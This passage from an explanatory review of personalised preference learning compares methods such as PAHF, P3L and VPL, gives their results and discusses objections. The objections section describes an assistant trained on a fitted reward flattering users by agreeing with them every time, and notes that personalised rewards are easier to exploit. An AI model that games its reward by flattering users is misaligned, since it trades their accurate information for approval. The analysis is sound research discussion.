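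Liang and colleagues support this division of labour with a mathematical argument. After a user's preferences change, the number of mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of tasks unless the user corrects the assistant, in which case each change leads to about one mistake. The assistant asks questions when a request is ambiguous. If each question has four equally informative replies, two questions reduce the chance of error to about one in sixteen. They assume that a single correction reveals everything that has changed, but learning that Kate now likes coffee doesn't tell the assistant what she now wants for lunch.

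They tested the assistant in four phases:

1. It starts with no notes and learns about each user from answers and corrections.
2. It handles new requests from the same users without any feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and it can learn from feedback again.
4. It handles new requests from the changed users, again without feedback.

One set of tasks involved fetching and placing objects around a home or office, with 40 users and 30 tasks per user in each phase. The other involved shopping, with 20 users and 45 tasks each. The shopper had to choose one of three products or none, and a single unacceptable feature ruled a product out. Language models played the users, whose tastes were often deliberately odd so that the assistant couldn't succeed by common sense. These are the success rates in the two phases without feedback, in per cent:

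| Assistant | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Notes and questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Notes and corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Notes, questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse after the change than one with no notes. It kept acting on outdated notes and rarely asked about them. Corrections solved most of this problem, and adding questions raised success by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped most in the first round of learning, when the assistants that could ask made far fewer mistakes than those that had to guess and wait for a correction.

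The rows are easier to compare than the columns. In the household tasks, even the assistant without notes did better after the change, so the new preferences were probably easier to guess.

Each simulated user's preferences also changed only once, so replacing an old note was always right. A real user who asks for coffee after a bad night may want her usual drink again the next day. Partial pooling would give one unusual request little weight, whereas an assistant that rewrites its note gives it full weight. PAHF can reduce this error by recording the circumstances, as it did with Kate's tea, but only if the user mentions them.

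### What a varied population reveals

MRM's shared components help a new user only if earlier users revealed the components that matter for that user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) works out when a population of users does this. As in MRM, each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared components, and the observer has to learn both the weights and the components from users' choices.

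Suppose every earlier user values a unit of detail exactly as much as a unit of friendliness. Answer A has 3 units of detail and no friendliness, while answer B has 1 unit of detail and 2 of friendliness. These users are indifferent between the two answers, so the observer can learn only about the total from their choices. A newcomer who cares only about detail prefers A by 2 units, but the observer has never had to separate detail from friendliness. Observing a thousand more users with the same taste wouldn't help the observer separate them, but observing a few who valued detail more than friendliness would.

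Kang's condition requires the users' weights to vary enough to expose any component error that could change which answer is best. It is sufficient, but not necessary, for the users' weights to span every component. Kang also assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least some fixed amount.

If the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favouring the answers that look best has a total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If it learns from a fixed set of recorded choices, the number of choices it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the expected regret allowed. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore roughly doubles the part of that number that depends on ε.

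If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has some case where its total regret grows at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. Two versions of the components can then fit the choices almost equally well and still disagree about the best answer. The failure is mild, since the minimum regret only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, but the errors never completely stop.

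Both results count regret only from the learner's top-ranked answer, not from the worse answers it shows users while learning. They also cover only a fixed, finite set of users. They establish when those users' choices reveal the components, but not how many choices a new user would then have to make.

Kang simulated 10 users with 10 components for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, and regret levelled off early. These users all met the condition, so we can't tell from the simulation what happens when users don't. Kang was partly trying to explain why some researchers find that personalising helps while others find a shared reward does just as well. We still don't know whether the people in PRISM or Reddit TLDR vary in the required way.

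### Newcomers with goals nobody else had

A newcomer may have a goal that was missing from the training data altogether. To test this case, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, compare VPL with their own method, P3L, which looks for shared components in a different way:

1. A network summarises each recorded run of a task as a list of numbers.
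2. For every comparison, the program subtracts the numbers for the rejected run from those for the preferred run.
3. *Principal component analysis*, a standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most, extracts a few directions from these differences. The program also keeps the opposite of each direction, because one user may want what another avoids.
4. A new user compares some runs, and each direction gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts these choices. A direction that typically gives them a probability of 90 per cent gets nine times the weight of one that gives them 10 per cent.

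One version of P3L trains the network in the first step using the identities of the people who made the comparisons. The other version works with anonymous comparisons, which VPL can't do.

The tests used simulated driving and a simulated robot arm. Each user cared about one thing, such as speed, keeping to the right-hand lane or reaching a particular target. The researchers trained each method on some of the users and then gave it 30 comparisons from a user with a different goal. These are the percentages of that user's other choices predicted correctly:

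| Method | Driving | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 42.7 | 42.3 |
| P3L, anonymous | 78.0 | 94.3 |
| P3L, with identities | 81.3 | 100.0 |

With new goals, VPL did worse than guessing on average, and its results varied widely, with standard deviations of 30 points or more. Even with familiar goals, it predicted only 66.7 per cent of choices in driving and 52.0 per cent with the robot arm. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL sometimes suffered from *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder produces nearly the same z for everyone and the reward network learns to ignore it. They also had to train a separate VPL model for each number of comparisons, while P3L could use any number.

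A model that predicts users' choices well may still lead an assistant to act badly. In a simulated kitchen where each user wanted one of four jobs done, P3L without user identities predicted 72 per cent of choices, but a robot trained on its rewards did the right job in only 5 per cent of attempts. With identities, P3L predicted 78 per cent of choices and the robot succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts. Cai, Li and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results don't show whether MRM would lead to better answers.

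### Objections to personalised rewards

A choice between two answers shows what a user liked at that moment, which may not be what is good for her. Someone learning to program may always pick the finished code over a hint. A model that predicts her choices perfectly would help her avoid learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies because her choices can't show whether she wants finished code or is giving in to temptation.

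The assistant could instead ask for the user's opinion later, when she has seen the result. Liang and colleagues based their correction step partly on earlier research that used hindsight to make assistants trained by RLHF more truthful. Asking later works well for drinks, which Kate can judge at once, but the programmer may not notice what she failed to learn until months later. An assistant that keeps notes could also ask about a user's longer-term goals and save the answer, but it would need a rule for cases where her goals and choices conflict. The assistant may also change her tastes while it learns them, just as a car's behavior can condition a driver to follow it.

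A fitted reward can also encourage flattery. Suppose a user choosing between two otherwise equal answers has a 60 per cent chance of picking the one that agrees with her. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of only 0.4, but an assistant trained to maximise the reward will agree with her every time in such cases. Cai, Li and colleagues warn that personalised rewards may amplify a user's biases, and that they are easier to exploit than shared ones because they are based on so little feedback.

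Shared rewards have the same weakness if most people like agreement, and a personal reward could spare a user who dislikes being flattered. Developers could also fix part of the reward, such as the part for accuracy, so that no user's choices can change it. Cai, Li and colleagues suggest a shared safety model that filters personalised answers, but they haven't tested one. None of the experiments in this section measured flattery, and their main measures couldn't detect it, because a model scores a point for correctly predicting that a user will pick the flattering answer.

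Personal models also contain private information. A note that someone prefers herbal tea when anxious reveals something about her health, and a list of numbers can identify a person without a name, as the chess models did. PAHF keeps each user's notes separate, so one user's notes don't affect answers to another, but this doesn't protect someone who shares an account. Cai, Li and colleagues recommend clear consent, storing less data and deleting it sooner. Anonymous P3L shows that developers can learn the shared components without knowing who made each comparison, though the assistant still needs information about the user it is serving. Written notes are easier for a user to check than a latent vector, because she can read them and ask for one to be deleted.

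Perhaps the most serious objection is that many of the users were artificial. Poddar and colleagues' users each followed a simple rule, Kalra and colleagues' each had a single goal, and language models simulated most of Liang and colleagues' users. Simulation lets researchers know what each user wants and change it when they choose. Poddar and colleagues also knew of no large, realistic dataset of diverse people's preferences that they could use instead. But VPL's results differed between simulated and real users, which suggests that success with artificial users is a poor guide to how much real ones will benefit.

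The data from real people are also limited. PRISM has a few conversations from each of its many participants, and Reddit TLDR has many judgements from only 40 people. Cai, Li and colleagues note that existing datasets mostly record preferences at a single point in time, so researchers still can't test how well an assistant would track a real person's changing preferences.
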